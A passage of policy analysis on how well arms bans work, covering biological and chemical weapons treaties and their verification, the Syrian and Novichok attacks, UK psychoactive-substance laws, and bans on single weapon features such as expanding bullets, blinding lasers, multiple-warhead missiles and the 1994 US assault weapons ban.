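### Iraq and the smaller programmes

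Iraq signed the Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, so it was not a full member when it built its biological weapons. It began serious work on them during its war with Iran in the 1980s, and after invading Kuwait in 1990 it rushed to fill bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It did not use them in the war that followed.

After Iraq's defeat, inspectors had the legal power to go almost anywhere there, a power the Convention did not provide. Even so, Iraq denied for four years that it had had an offensive programme. It admitted to one in July 1995, when the inspectors confronted it with evidence that it had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. It admitted much more the next month, after a senior official defected. The inspectors then had its main production plant demolished.

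In 2003 the United States and its allies made the opposite mistake. They invaded Iraq partly because they believed it still had biological weapons, but they found no stockpile and no active programme. Within 25 years, American intelligence agencies had underestimated one country's biological programme and wrongly concluded that another country had one. When facilities look ordinary, observers can miss a real weapons programme or suspect one that doesn't exist.

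Using published evidence on the past century, Carus counts 23 states that had, probably had or possibly had a biological weapons programme. The number active at one time ranged from none in 1920 to possibly as many as eight in 1990. Most programmes were small and crude, and many were short-lived. His figure for 1990 is well below some claims of the period, such as a British newspaper's 1991 report that 11 countries were defying the ban.

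The number of biological weapons programs probably peaked 15 years after the Convention entered into force, which counts against the Convention. But this count includes doubtful cases and gives a few scientists working on poisons for assassins the same weight as Biopreparat. It is a reasonable guide to how many governments were interested in biological weapons, but a poor guide to how many people their weapons could have killed.

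### Did the ban make the difference?

The best evidence that restraint reduced the danger is that the American stockpile no longer exists. The United States shut down its programme, one of the two most advanced in the world, and no later president has revived it. Most other known programmes also ended. The known attacks since 1945 have been unsophisticated, and Carus judges them essentially no more advanced than German sabotage in the First World War.

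The treaty may also have made the weapons less useful to those who kept them. A government that wants to deter an enemy has to let the enemy know what it has, but a member of the Convention cannot do this without admitting a violation. A member that keeps such weapons also has to limit its training and testing to what it can hide. North Korea parades its missiles, but no government today openly claims to possess biological weapons. This suggests the norm against these weapons has some force even among states that may be breaking it.

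But the Soviet Union expanded its programme while the United States ended its own. If each had accounted for half of the total danger in 1969, the danger from the Soviet programme would only have had to double to offset the American withdrawal. It probably more than doubled, since by the 1980s the programme had tens of thousands of staff and was using genetic techniques that had not existed in 1969. By this measure, the danger from state programmes was probably greater in the late 1980s than before the ban.

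That before-and-after comparison doesn't settle whether the ban failed, because the Soviet Union might have expanded its programme anyway. Ovchinnikov's argument about genetics did not depend on the treaty. If the Americans had continued, both countries might have ended up with programmes as large as the Soviet one became. But Soviet leaders may also have found the weapons more attractive once they expected to be the only country with a large arsenal.

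Another objection is that the ban deserves little credit because the weapons were unattractive. Britain gave up its offensive programme in the 1950s, long before the Convention, once it had nuclear weapons. The American armed forces gave up theirs with little resistance. If nuclear powers had little use for biological weapons, some programmes would have ended without the Convention.

The Soviet case also shows that biological weapons must have had some value to at least one nuclear power. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads, yet it spent heavily on biological weapons for two decades and risked disgrace to keep them. Biopreparat, part of that program, is usually cited as proof that the Convention failed, but it is also the best evidence that the Convention banned something a major government wanted.

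The ban seems to have helped end or discourage programmes in countries that were only mildly interested in biological weapons, but to have done little to stop the Soviet Union, which was determined to have them. Its effect on the United States is hard to separate from that of Nixon's earlier decision to give up the weapons. The Convention made that decision harder to reverse, because a later president who wanted the weapons back would have had to break the treaty or withdraw from it.

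The ban seems to have caused only a modest shift to other weapons. The United States relied on its chemical and nuclear weapons instead, but it already had both, and there is little sign that it built more of them to replace the biological ones. The ban also did not hold back biology. The biotechnology industry grew up in the decades after 1972, which is evidence that people can give up a harmful use of a technology without losing the useful ones. But that growth has also made work on biological weapons easier to do and to disguise.

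Some danger also remained in the research that the ban permitted. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The Federal Bureau of Investigation concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a vaccine scientist at the army's Fort Detrick laboratory. He killed himself before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax had come from. If the Bureau was right, the anthrax came from a defensive programme that the Convention allows.

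### Which countries are accused now

The U.S. Department of State assesses each year whether other countries keep their arms control promises. In its report covering 2024, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the department accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the Convention and raises lesser concerns about China and Iran. It uses "violation" for a firm finding and "concern" when the facts or the law remain uncertain.

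| Country | American assessment for 2024 | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme, in violation | It absorbed the Soviet programme without dismantling it, and is renovating old military laboratories |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme, in violation | It can produce agents for military use, and has filed no report on its activities since 1990 |
| China | Concern | Military institutions study toxins, and it has never disclosed a past programme |
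| Iran | Concern | Military-linked institutions do dual-use research, and its reports are rare and incomplete |

These are the conclusions of one government, and much of the evidence for them is secret. The department says Russia's renovated sites "could support" an offensive programme, which is also true of many laboratories that do nothing illegal. The list also does not show that violations are spreading. Russia was the only country covered in the biological section of the 2018 edition, and the 2019 edition added others (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2019), but some of those cases were decades old.

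In the entry on Iran, the U.S. Department of State concedes that it has difficulty telling some of Iran's permitted work on public health, medicines and defence from work that the Convention would prohibit. It also does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep a weapons option open. An intelligence agency with satellites and informers can therefore watch a laboratory for years without learning whether its work is prohibited.

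Russia denies having an offensive programme and accuses the United States of having one. In 2022, after invading Ukraine, it alleged that American-funded laboratories there were doing military biological work. The United States and Ukraine replied that the laboratories monitored diseases and protected public health. Russia then became the first country to use the Convention's procedure for complaining to the Security Council. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. Most governments evidently did not find the charge convincing, and the vote also showed how little the procedure can do when permanent members are on both sides of a dispute.

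### Attempts to add verification

Governments have tried to strengthen the Convention more than once. After Yeltsin's admission, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites. Western experts visited several Biopreparat institutes, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the arrangement collapsed within a few years.

A larger effort began in 1995, when members started to negotiate a legally binding protocol. It would have required them to declare relevant facilities, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat, and that visits could expose trade secrets and details of defences against biological attack. Joy had predicted in 2000 that companies would resist intrusive checks for much the same reason.

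Supporters of the protocol replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder and more expensive. They could also point to American conduct as a reason for more openness. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the United States had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant for testing how easily terrorists might make biological agents. The government described both projects as defensive, and they may well have been, but American officials would probably have called the same projects a violation if they had discovered them in Iran.

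The deadlock lasted until 2022, when members set up a working group on strengthening the Convention. Its remit includes verification, and it has spent much of its time on two proposed bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to help countries use biology peacefully. Members still disagree about basic matters. According to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), at a session in February 2026 the United States wanted future talks on verification to concentrate on Articles I and II, which contain the central prohibitions. Many others wanted verification to apply more widely, including, for some, to the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes. Some also held that verification must be legally binding to be effective.

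By the end of the August session, most of the text was close to agreement. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the Convention's support staff had marked 93.5% of the draft in green (agreed) or yellow. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were privately wondering whether to work through the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, members still disagreed about transfers of biological materials and equipment because some want easier access while others want to keep their right to refuse exports.

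UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the working group's final session for 7–11 December 2026. Even a completely successful session would not lead to inspections. On verification, members broadly agree only that their 2027 review conference should set up another group to discuss it.

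## Should a ban list forbidden items or forbid a purpose?

The Biological Weapons Convention defines what it bans by purpose and doesn't list specific germs. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, also defines its ban by purpose, but its negotiators added lists of named chemicals and created an agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to carry out inspections. The OPCW has 193 member states. Israel has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have neither signed nor ratified it.

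### One purpose and three lists

Article II of the Convention sets out the general-purpose criterion, under which chemical weapons include all "toxic chemicals and their precursors, except where intended for purposes not prohibited" (quoted in Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020, *Updating the CWC*). Precursors are the ingredients of a toxic chemical. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, defence against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The amount also has to suit the purpose, as in the biological treaty.

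This rule covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, as well as everyday chemicals when somebody turns them into weapons. Like Nixon's final rule on toxins, it applies regardless of how a poison was made. The distinction between permitted and forbidden purposes can be narrow, since police may use tear gas against a riot but an army may not use it as a method of warfare.

Because inspectors cannot check a purpose directly, the Convention also has three *schedules*, or lists of named chemicals, which tell them where to look.

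| Schedule | What it lists | What members must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons agents and precursors with few or no other uses | Describe each facility, declare its planned work every year and admit inspectors |
| 2 | Chemicals with both weapons uses and considerable peaceful uses, usually made in smaller amounts | Declare past and planned activity at plants, which inspectors may visit |
| 3 | Chemicals that could serve as weapons but that industry uses widely | Much the same, with lighter inspection |

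Listing a chemical makes violations easier to prove. If inspectors find a large undeclared batch of a Schedule 1 chemical, its owner has broken the rules whatever the batch was for. If the chemical is unlisted, the accuser has to show that somebody meant to poison people with it. But a weapons designer can read the schedules and look for an equally deadly chemical that they leave out. A ban on the purpose makes that weapon illegal too, although it does little to help anyone find it.

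### What happened to the stockpiles

The OPCW (2023) confirmed on 7 July 2023 that its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared. It had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes since 1997. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States 27,770, together roughly 94% of the total. Both missed a 2012 deadline, with Russia finishing in 2017 and the United States finishing last.

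No comparable figure exists for biological weapons, because nobody was responsible for counting them. Under the chemical treaty, inspection also prevented the kind of suspicion that had followed Nixon's renunciation, because each side could rely on international inspectors who had watched the other destroy its weapons.

The treaty doesn't account for all of the destruction. In 1985, eight years before the Convention opened for signature, the US Congress ordered the army to destroy its older chemical weapons. Many of the munitions were ageing, and the end of the Cold War had removed the main reason for keeping them. Without the treaty, the United States would probably have destroyed much of its stockpile, though Russia might have been slower to do so.

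Inspectors can also count only the stocks they know about. Albania joined the Convention in 1994 but did not acknowledge its 16 tonnes of mustard agent until 2003. More seriously, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* notes that the OPCW and many countries have accused Russia and Syria of keeping secret stocks and using them.

### Sarin and chlorine in Syria

Syria had not joined the Convention when rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013. It joined within weeks, under threat of American air strikes, and declared 1,308 tonnes of mustard agent and precursor chemicals. The OPCW announced in January 2016 that all of this had been destroyed.

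The attacks continued. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible for several more, including chlorine attacks in April 2014 and March 2015 and a sarin attack in April 2017. They blamed the Islamic State group for two others. In 2023 the OPCW found reasonable grounds to believe that the government had also carried out a chlorine attack in 2018.

Chlorine is on none of the schedules, and listing it would make little sense. Waterworks and factories all over the world use it, so inspectors would have too many sites to visit and would learn little from finding it at any of them. A chlorine bomb is illegal only because of the general-purpose criterion. Sarin is on Schedule 1, so the 2017 attack implies that Syria had either hidden some of its stock or made more.

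Even so, disarmament probably reduced the danger to Syrians. Chlorine is much less lethal than sarin, so switching from sarin to chlorine restores only part of the danger. Disarmament also removed over a thousand tonnes of material from a country in civil war, where armed groups might have captured it. But the treaty failed to stop a government that was willing to lie to inspectors and had an ally, Russia, to protect it from punishment.

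### An unlisted poison in Salisbury

In March 2018 somebody tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with poison in Salisbury, England. The poison also injured his daughter and two police officers. In late June, Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess, who lived in a nearby town, found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same poison. Sturgess sprayed it on her wrists and later died. Britain accused Russia and charged two of its intelligence officers, but Russia denied involvement.

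The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Using it was plainly illegal under the general-purpose criterion, but no Novichok was on the schedules. Costanzi and Koblentz report that Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but did not try to list them, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of weapon. Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet weapons chemist, later described the agents in a book, but they remained unlisted. Kelle (2022) notes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the schedules did not change from 1997 until June 2020.

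Leaving Novichoks off the list mattered less for judging the attack than for detecting preparations for it. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, and nobody seriously argued that using it was lawful because it was unlisted. But before the amendment, a laboratory could work with Novichoks for a permitted purpose, such as defensive research, without declaring them as scheduled chemicals.

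Canada, the Netherlands and the United States then proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia replied with its own proposal, which included chemicals that American weapons scientists had once studied. Russia formally objected to the Western proposal, but then dropped the part of its own that other members would not accept. In November 2019 the members adopted both proposals by consensus. Kelle calls this a "temporary island of cooperation" among members who were otherwise deadlocked over Syria.

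The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, more than two years after the attack. Because of the delay, members did not have to declare facilities they had dismantled before that date. In April 2018 Russia had announced that it would demolish the research centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, Novichoks were first developed. The new rules also exempt laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine. That exemption is sensible when the worry is an arsenal measured in tonnes, but the amount that fits in a perfume bottle, which is less than 100 grams, can be enough for an attack.

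The members had amended the list in response to an earlier attack, but in April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz warned that the amendment still left out some related agents. Four months later somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, apparently with one of the omitted agents, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control*.

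A complete list probably wouldn't have saved anyone. In 2017 North Korean agents killed Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of their country's leader, with VX, which had been on Schedule 1 from the start. Listing more agents would help with inspections and export controls, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies argues, but an assassin needs very little poison and would not declare it. Kelle wants members to reaffirm the general-purpose criterion so that nobody treats the schedules as the full extent of the ban.

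### Who is complying now

The clearest recent figures are about members' annual declarations. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) records that 72 members had reported on their 2025 activities by the deadline of 31 March 2026, compared with 76 a year earlier. Of the 90 members that eventually declared relevant activity for 2024, 21 missed the deadline. Twenty-four members declared plans for Schedule 1 facilities in 2026. Russia is not among them, but neither is Germany, so absence from the list is not evidence of cheating.

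Accusations of real violations come mainly from governments. In 2022 the US State Department found that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had failed to keep their commitments, and that Russia had an undeclared chemical weapons programme (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*). Its 2024 findings again faulted Russia, Iran and Syria, whose government fell that December. The charges against Russia now included using riot control agents in its war against Ukraine. The Convention lets members possess these agents for purposes such as policing, but bans their use as a method of warfare. Any member can demand an inspection of another at short notice, but none did in the Convention's first 25 years.

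The arms control scholars Jason Enia and Jeffrey Fields compared the chemical and biological weapons regimes, meaning the treaties and the institutions and expectations around them. They judged both healthier than the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons, mainly because there was a strong norm against possessing or spreading either kind of weapon, which they thought the treaties' institutions supported well. In their view, this norm made up for some troubling behaviour, such as the disputes over late destruction of chemical stockpiles.

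They were writing before Salisbury and most of the later Syrian attacks, which are much harder to excuse than a missed deadline. The norm they described has partly survived, since the accused governments deny using chemical weapons rather than claim a right to them. But the Soviet Union also publicly endorsed the norm against biological weapons while it ran Biopreparat. The chemical treaty added a way to find and destroy large stockpiles. It has done much less about small, secret programmes, which are also the main weakness of the biological treaty.

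### Drugs that keep changing

Drug laws usually started with lists. Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 controls specified substances, and manufacturers responded with analogues, slightly altered drugs that had similar effects but were not yet illegal. Shops sold them openly as "legal highs". The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) cites a European monitoring agency's count of 48 new substances in 2011 and 101 in 2014.

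One response is to ban a whole class at once. The United States passed a law in 1986 against drugs "substantially similar" to listed ones, and in December 2016 Britain banned a whole generation of synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis. Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act went further and defined banned substances by their effect. Since May 2016, it has prohibited making or supplying, for human consumption, any substance that can affect someone's mental functioning or emotional state by acting on the central nervous system. That definition covers coffee and beer, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines. It punishes possession only in prisons and other places of custody.

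The Home Office compared conditions before and after the Act. In its review, "new psychoactive substances" means roughly those the Act covers.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 16–59 using new psychoactive substances, England and Wales | 244,000 (2015/16) | 121,000 (2017/18) |
| Related deaths in a year, England and Wales | 42 | 30 |
| Related deaths in a year, Scotland | 125 | 304 |
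| Adults in treatment for these drugs in prisons and other secure settings, England | 3,609 | 4,816 |
| Substances newly identified in the UK in a year | 8 | 8 |

Open sales of these drugs nearly disappeared, and 332 shops stopped selling them. Use halved among adults in the general population while overall drug use did not fall, so the Home Office reasonably credits the Act with much of the decline. But some of the improvement began before the Act. Calls to the National Poisons Information Service about these drugs fell from 669 to 464 in the year before it, when police and local officials were already closing shops, and then to 143 in the year after.

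The figures on deaths are harder to interpret. Those for England and Wales are too small to show a trend, and most of the Scottish increase involved etizolam, a sedative that people often took with heroin or methadone. The Home Office could not measure how many users had switched to other drugs, so it could not say whether the Act reduced the total harm from drugs. The campaign group Transform, in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), read the Home Office's review as an admission of failure, because sales had moved to street dealers and use among children and homeless people had not fallen. But the review found that use among homeless people had fallen sharply in some places and not at all in others.

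The Act was also supposed to end the "cat and mouse" game between chemists and legislators. The Home Office concluded that it had not, although its evidence came from a small number of samples. One possible reason is that the 1971 list still carried heavier penalties, so manufacturers could gain by avoiding it. Another is that manufacturers sell worldwide, and many other countries still ban drugs by name.

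People often complain that broad definitions burden legitimate research. A laboratory that tests thousands of compounds might not know which ones affect the mind, and therefore which ones it needs permission to hold. The Act exempts research, and the Home Office knew of no evidence that the Act had harmed any exempted activity. This is reassuring, but scientists seldom leave evidence when they quietly drop a project. The wider cannabinoid ban also needed exceptions for several compounds with medical uses.

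Even when a law defines drugs by their effect, the authorities must still examine substances one at a time. To prosecute, they must match a seized sample to a reference substance and show that it is psychoactive, which may require new tests if nobody has studied it before. Defendants disputed whether the Act covered nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, until the Court of Appeal ruled that it did. In 2013/14, before the Act, 2.3% of adults used the gas, and the same share used it in 2017/18, after the Act. In November 2023 the government added nitrous oxide by name to the drugs controlled under the 1971 Act, which made it illegal to possess the gas for its effects.

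## Do bans on a single feature of a weapon work?

A government can also ban one feature of a weapon and leave the rest legal. How much this helps depends on whether the feature causes the danger or only marks the weapons that people fear. Many fast cars have spoilers, but banning spoilers wouldn't slow them down the way banning large engines might.

| Feature restricted | Targeted danger | What stayed legal |
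|---|---|---|
| Bullets that expand or flatten in the body (1899) | Wounds worse than an army needs to stop a soldier | Other rifle bullets |
| Lasers designed to blind people permanently (1995) | Deliberate blinding in war | Dazzlers, rangefinders and lasers aimed at equipment |
| Several warheads on one land-based missile (START II, signed in 1993) | A reward for striking first in a crisis | Single-warhead land missiles, and several warheads on submarine missiles |
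| Military-style features on semi-automatic guns, and large magazines (United States, 1994) | Deaths and injuries from guns that fire many shots quickly | Guns with at most one listed feature, and anything made before the ban |

### Expanding bullets

For most of the nineteenth century bullets were made of soft lead, which tends to flatten when it hits a person. In 1874 Sweden proposed that states treat these bullets like the exploding ones they had renounced six years earlier. According to *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026), the proposal failed because changing to harder metal would have cost too much. Armies then adopted smokeless powder, which put more force on the bullet, so they had to enclose the lead in a hard metal jacket. A fully jacketed bullet generally keeps its shape. By 1899 the major armies had therefore already paid to switch to jacketed bullets, for technical rather than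 humanitarian reasons.

British soldiers in the colonies complained that the new jacketed bullets passed through people without stopping them. In 1895 the army began altering the bullets at its Dum Dum arsenal near Calcutta to make them expand. At the 1899 Hague Peace Conference, Swiss and Dutch delegates proposed banning such bullets. In their view, a jacketed bullet could already put a soldier out of action, so any further injury was useless.

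The *Declaration on the Use of Bullets Which Expand or Flatten Easily* forbids such bullets, such as those with a hard envelope that does not entirely cover the core or that has incisions. It binds its members only in wars against each other. The peoples Britain was fighting in its colonies were not members, so the ban did not cover the use of these bullets against them, which had provoked it. Britain joined in August 1907 (UK Government, *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague*, 1907).

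States seem to have obeyed the 1899 ban on expanding bullets. Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, knew of allegations but no proven violations. They regard the rule as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed, and note that the founding statute of the International Criminal Court repeats its wording. Armies were giving up an effective bullet, since hunters and many police forces still choose it.

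Whether a bullet is fully or partly jacketed affects the wound it makes. *Wound Ballistics* (2008), a film guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes shots into blocks of soap, which stand in for flesh. Fully and partly jacketed bullets of the same calibre, mass and speed leave different tracks in the soap.

A lawful bullet can also make a large wound, for example by turning sideways in the body or breaking up. Coupland (1999), in *Clinical and legal significance of fragmentation of bullets*, studied 5,933 bullet wounds in 5,215 people treated at Red Cross hospitals. X-rays showed bullet fragments in 347 of the wounds, and 72% of these were large, meaning that a surgeon could detect a cavity. Of the 5,586 wounds without fragments, 52% were large. If the wounds with fragments had been large only as often as the others, there would have been about 70 fewer large wounds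 out of 3,166, or roughly 2%.

That sum does not measure what the Declaration achieved. Coupland warns that fragments don't prove anyone used an illegal bullet, and most of his patients were presumably shot with legal ones. If armies had been free to use expanding bullets, the wounds might have been much worse. But by his figures, more than half of bullet wounds can be large even where fragments are absent, so a soldier protected by the ban still faces much of the suffering it was meant to prevent. Wound size is also an imperfect measure of suffering. *Pain, medicine and the monitoring of war violence*, a history of such measurements from 1868 to 1918, argues that the attempt to quantify pain introduced biases and drew attention away from treating it.

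Coupland wanted future law to consider how much energy a bullet can transfer to the body, as well as how it is built. Switzerland drafted a protocol on small-calibre weapons in the 1990s, but governments did not adopt it. A rule based on effects would target the danger more directly but be harder to apply, because the same bullet does different damage depending on the range and the part of the body it hits. An expert group whose findings were published by an international physicians' organisation (IPPNW, 2023) found that ordinary weapons cause the most severe grade of wound in fewer than 10% of those who survive to reach hospital. The group also acknowledged that legitimate rifle bullets can cause large wounds.

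### Blinding lasers

Looking directly into even a low-power laser beam can destroy the part of the retina that sees fine detail, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Stronger beams can cause bleeding inside the eye. By the early 1990s several armies were developing portable lasers that could cause these injuries at a distance, and campaigners, led by the Red Cross, wanted a ban before the weapons spread.

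The United States at first objected to a ban on blinding lasers. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes its delegate, Michael Matheson, arguing in January 1995 that the problems a ban would cause for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit. Armies use lasers to measure the distance to a target and to guide bombs, and both kinds can injure eyes. Nine months later, governments adopted a protocol with much narrower wording.

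Article 1 of the United Nations' *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use* (1995) forbids the use of any laser weapon "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if it has other combat functions too. It protects only what it calls "unenhanced vision". Each part of this wording leaves something out:

- "Specifically designed" excludes a rangefinder that happens to blind someone.
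- "Permanent" excludes dazzlers, which overwhelm a person's sight for a short time.
- "Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye or an eye with glasses, so the article does not cover a laser designed to harm people only when they look through binoculars or a gunsight.

The protocol also forbids members to transfer blinding lasers to anyone, but it does not forbid making or keeping them. Article 2 of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) requires members to take all feasible precautions against permanent blindness when they use other lasers, including training their troops. Article 3 does not prohibit incidental blinding. The ban therefore depends less on a laser's physical properties than it seems to. A beam that dazzles a distant driver may burn the retina of someone close by, so an inspector could not always tell from a laser's power alone whether it was banned, and would also need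 to know what its designers intended.

The American army cancelled its Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted device for attacking enemy optics, around the time governments adopted the protocol. China had been advertising the ZM-87, a blinding laser, at arms fairs and reportedly stopped making it around 2000. No army is known to have used purpose-built blinding lasers on a large scale since.

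Sceptics can fairly say that armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. A laser needs a clear line of sight, and smoke or fog weakens it. A soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot that person instead. Armies kept the lasers they valued most, including those for disabling sensors, and Matheson's objection was much weaker once the wording protected those lasers.

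A ban can be worthwhile even if states give up little by accepting it. Lasers are silent, and their price has fallen a great deal since 1995, so blinding weapons might have become attractive to militias and terrorists as well as armies. Nobody can say how likely that was, because the ban came before the weapons were in general use. The banned feature is certainly the cause of the harm here, since blinding people is itself the harm, but the protocol prevents only blinding by weapons designed to blind.

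### Several warheads on one missile

In 1970 the United States began deploying land-based missiles that each carried several nuclear warheads and could send them to different targets. The Soviet Union soon had these multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) too. They were a cheap way to add warheads, but they changed what a country could gain by attacking first.

Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker has enough for only 50 silos, even if it fires everything. If each carries ten, the attacker can cover all 100 silos with 20 missiles and still have 80 left. Both governments can work this out, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire before it loses its missiles, even if it would prefer not to fight.

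The danger also depends on how accurate the warheads are and whether an enemy can find the missiles. Submarines at sea are hard to find, so putting several warheads on each of their missiles does not give an enemy the same incentive to attack. The START II treaty, which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but allowed them on submarines for this reason.

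The ban would have affected Russia more because Russia kept a larger share of its warheads on land. It would have had to scrap its most powerful missiles and either pay for new single-warhead ones or accept a smaller force. The US Senate approved the treaty in 1996. The Russian parliament did not approve it until 2000, and only on condition that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, stayed in force. The United States left that treaty in June 2002, and Russia declared the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never taken effect.

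The United States then did much of what START II would have required of it. By 2005 it had retired the ten-warhead Peacekeeper missile. In 2010 it decided to reduce every Minuteman III, its remaining land-based missile, to one warhead, and it finished in 2014. Russia kept its multiple-warhead land missiles and built new ones, and China has since put several warheads on some of its own.

Limiting each Minuteman to one warhead made US silos less rewarding targets, which was worth doing even though Russia did not reciprocate. It did less to reassure Russia about the safety of Russian silos, because American submarine missiles still carry several warheads and have become accurate enough to threaten hardened targets. Part of the danger therefore moved from land to sea. The United States could also reverse the change, because it kept spare warheads and can still fit more than one on some Minutemen.

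New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each but let them decide how many to put on each missile. The cap indirectly limited the number of warheads per missile until the treaty expired in February 2026. American restraint in putting multiple warheads on a missile now rests on policy, which a president can change without breaking a treaty.

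### The 1994 assault weapons ban

The US Congress banned the manufacture, transfer and possession of certain "assault weapons" for ten years from September 1994. The guns were semi-automatic, which means that they fire one bullet for each squeeze of the trigger and reload themselves. The law named some models and banned others through a features test. A rifle that accepted a detachable magazine, the container that feeds in ammunition, was illegal if it had two or more of these:

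- a folding or telescoping stock
- a protruding pistol grip
- a bayonet mount
- a flash hider, or a threaded barrel that could take one
- a grenade launcher

The law separately banned most magazines that held more than ten rounds. It exempted about 1.5 million assault weapons and at least 25 million large magazines because they were made before it took effect.

Manufacturers could comply with the federal assault weapons ban by removing a part or two. The maker of the TEC-9, the assault weapon that criminals used most, removed its threaded barrel and barrel shroud and sold the result as the AB-10, for "after ban" (Koper, Woods and Roth 2004, *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*). Congress had considered banning "substantial substitutes" but dropped the idea while drafting the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* reports that opponents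 of the ban considered the features largely cosmetic. The Violence Policy Center (2004), which campaigns for gun control, also complained of "slight, cosmetic differences" and estimated that the industry had made more than a million assault weapons since the ban.

Christopher Koper, a criminologist, led the main evaluation of the ban for the US Department of Justice. His team first examined prices and production to see whether the ban had made the guns scarcer, then police records to see whether criminals used them less. Finally, it examined whether shootings had become less deadly. Manufacturers had partly defeated the ban before it began by increasing production. Prices rose by more than 50% while Congress was debating, but manufacturers made more than twice their usual number of assault weapons in 1994, and prices had nearly returned to normal by early 1996.

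Before the ban, most studies found that assault weapons accounted for about 2% of gun crimes, and at most 8%. After the ban, their share of the guns that police recovered fell by 17% to 72% in the six places studied. The second column below also includes the legal near-copies.

| Place | Change in share: banned guns | Change in share: banned guns and near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | −34% | −29% |
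| Miami-Dade | −32% | −30% |
| St Louis | −32% | −24% |
| Boston | −72% | −60% |
| Milwaukee (murder cases) | −17% | +2% |
| Anchorage area (serious crimes) | −40% | −40% |

The Milwaukee and Anchorage figures are based on about 30 guns or fewer, so they could easily be due to chance. In the other places, near-copies offset only a modest part of the decline. Most of the decline came from assault pistols, whose buyers seemed less satisfied with the altered versions. Rifle owners switched readily, and by 1999 manufacturers were making more of the legal AR-15-type rifles than they had made of that type in 1994.

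Assault weapons also declined nationally, from 5.4% of the guns that police asked the federal government to trace in 1992–93 to 1.6% in 2001–02. Part of the drop occurred because police, who had been especially likely to trace assault weapons, later began tracing many more ordinary guns.

By the accounting rule introduced earlier, if assault weapons were used in 2% of gun crimes and that use fell by 35%, gun crime would fall by only 0.7%, even if nobody who gave up an assault weapon used another gun instead. Most of them probably could have used another gun. Restricting large magazines had more potential to reduce gun crime, since guns equipped with them accounted for 14% to 26% of gun crimes. But their use held steady or rose until at least the late 1990s, because so many old ones were still on sale and importers brought in another 4.7 million from 1995 to 2000.

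Koper and colleagues found no sign that shootings had become less deadly. About 2.9% of violent gun crimes ended in a death both before the ban and in 2001–02. Gun murders fell steeply in the 1990s, but the team could not attribute any of the fall to the ban. It also thought it was too early for a final verdict, because the stock of old magazines would take years to run down. The team's best evidence on the possible benefit came from a study of handgun attacks in Jersey City, where incidents with more than ten shots produced 4.7% of gunshot victims. On that basis, it estimated that a renewed ban could reduce gunshot victims by at most about 5%, and expected less. The estimate is based on six incidents. Still, even a 1% reduction would have meant 588 fewer gunshot victims in 2000.

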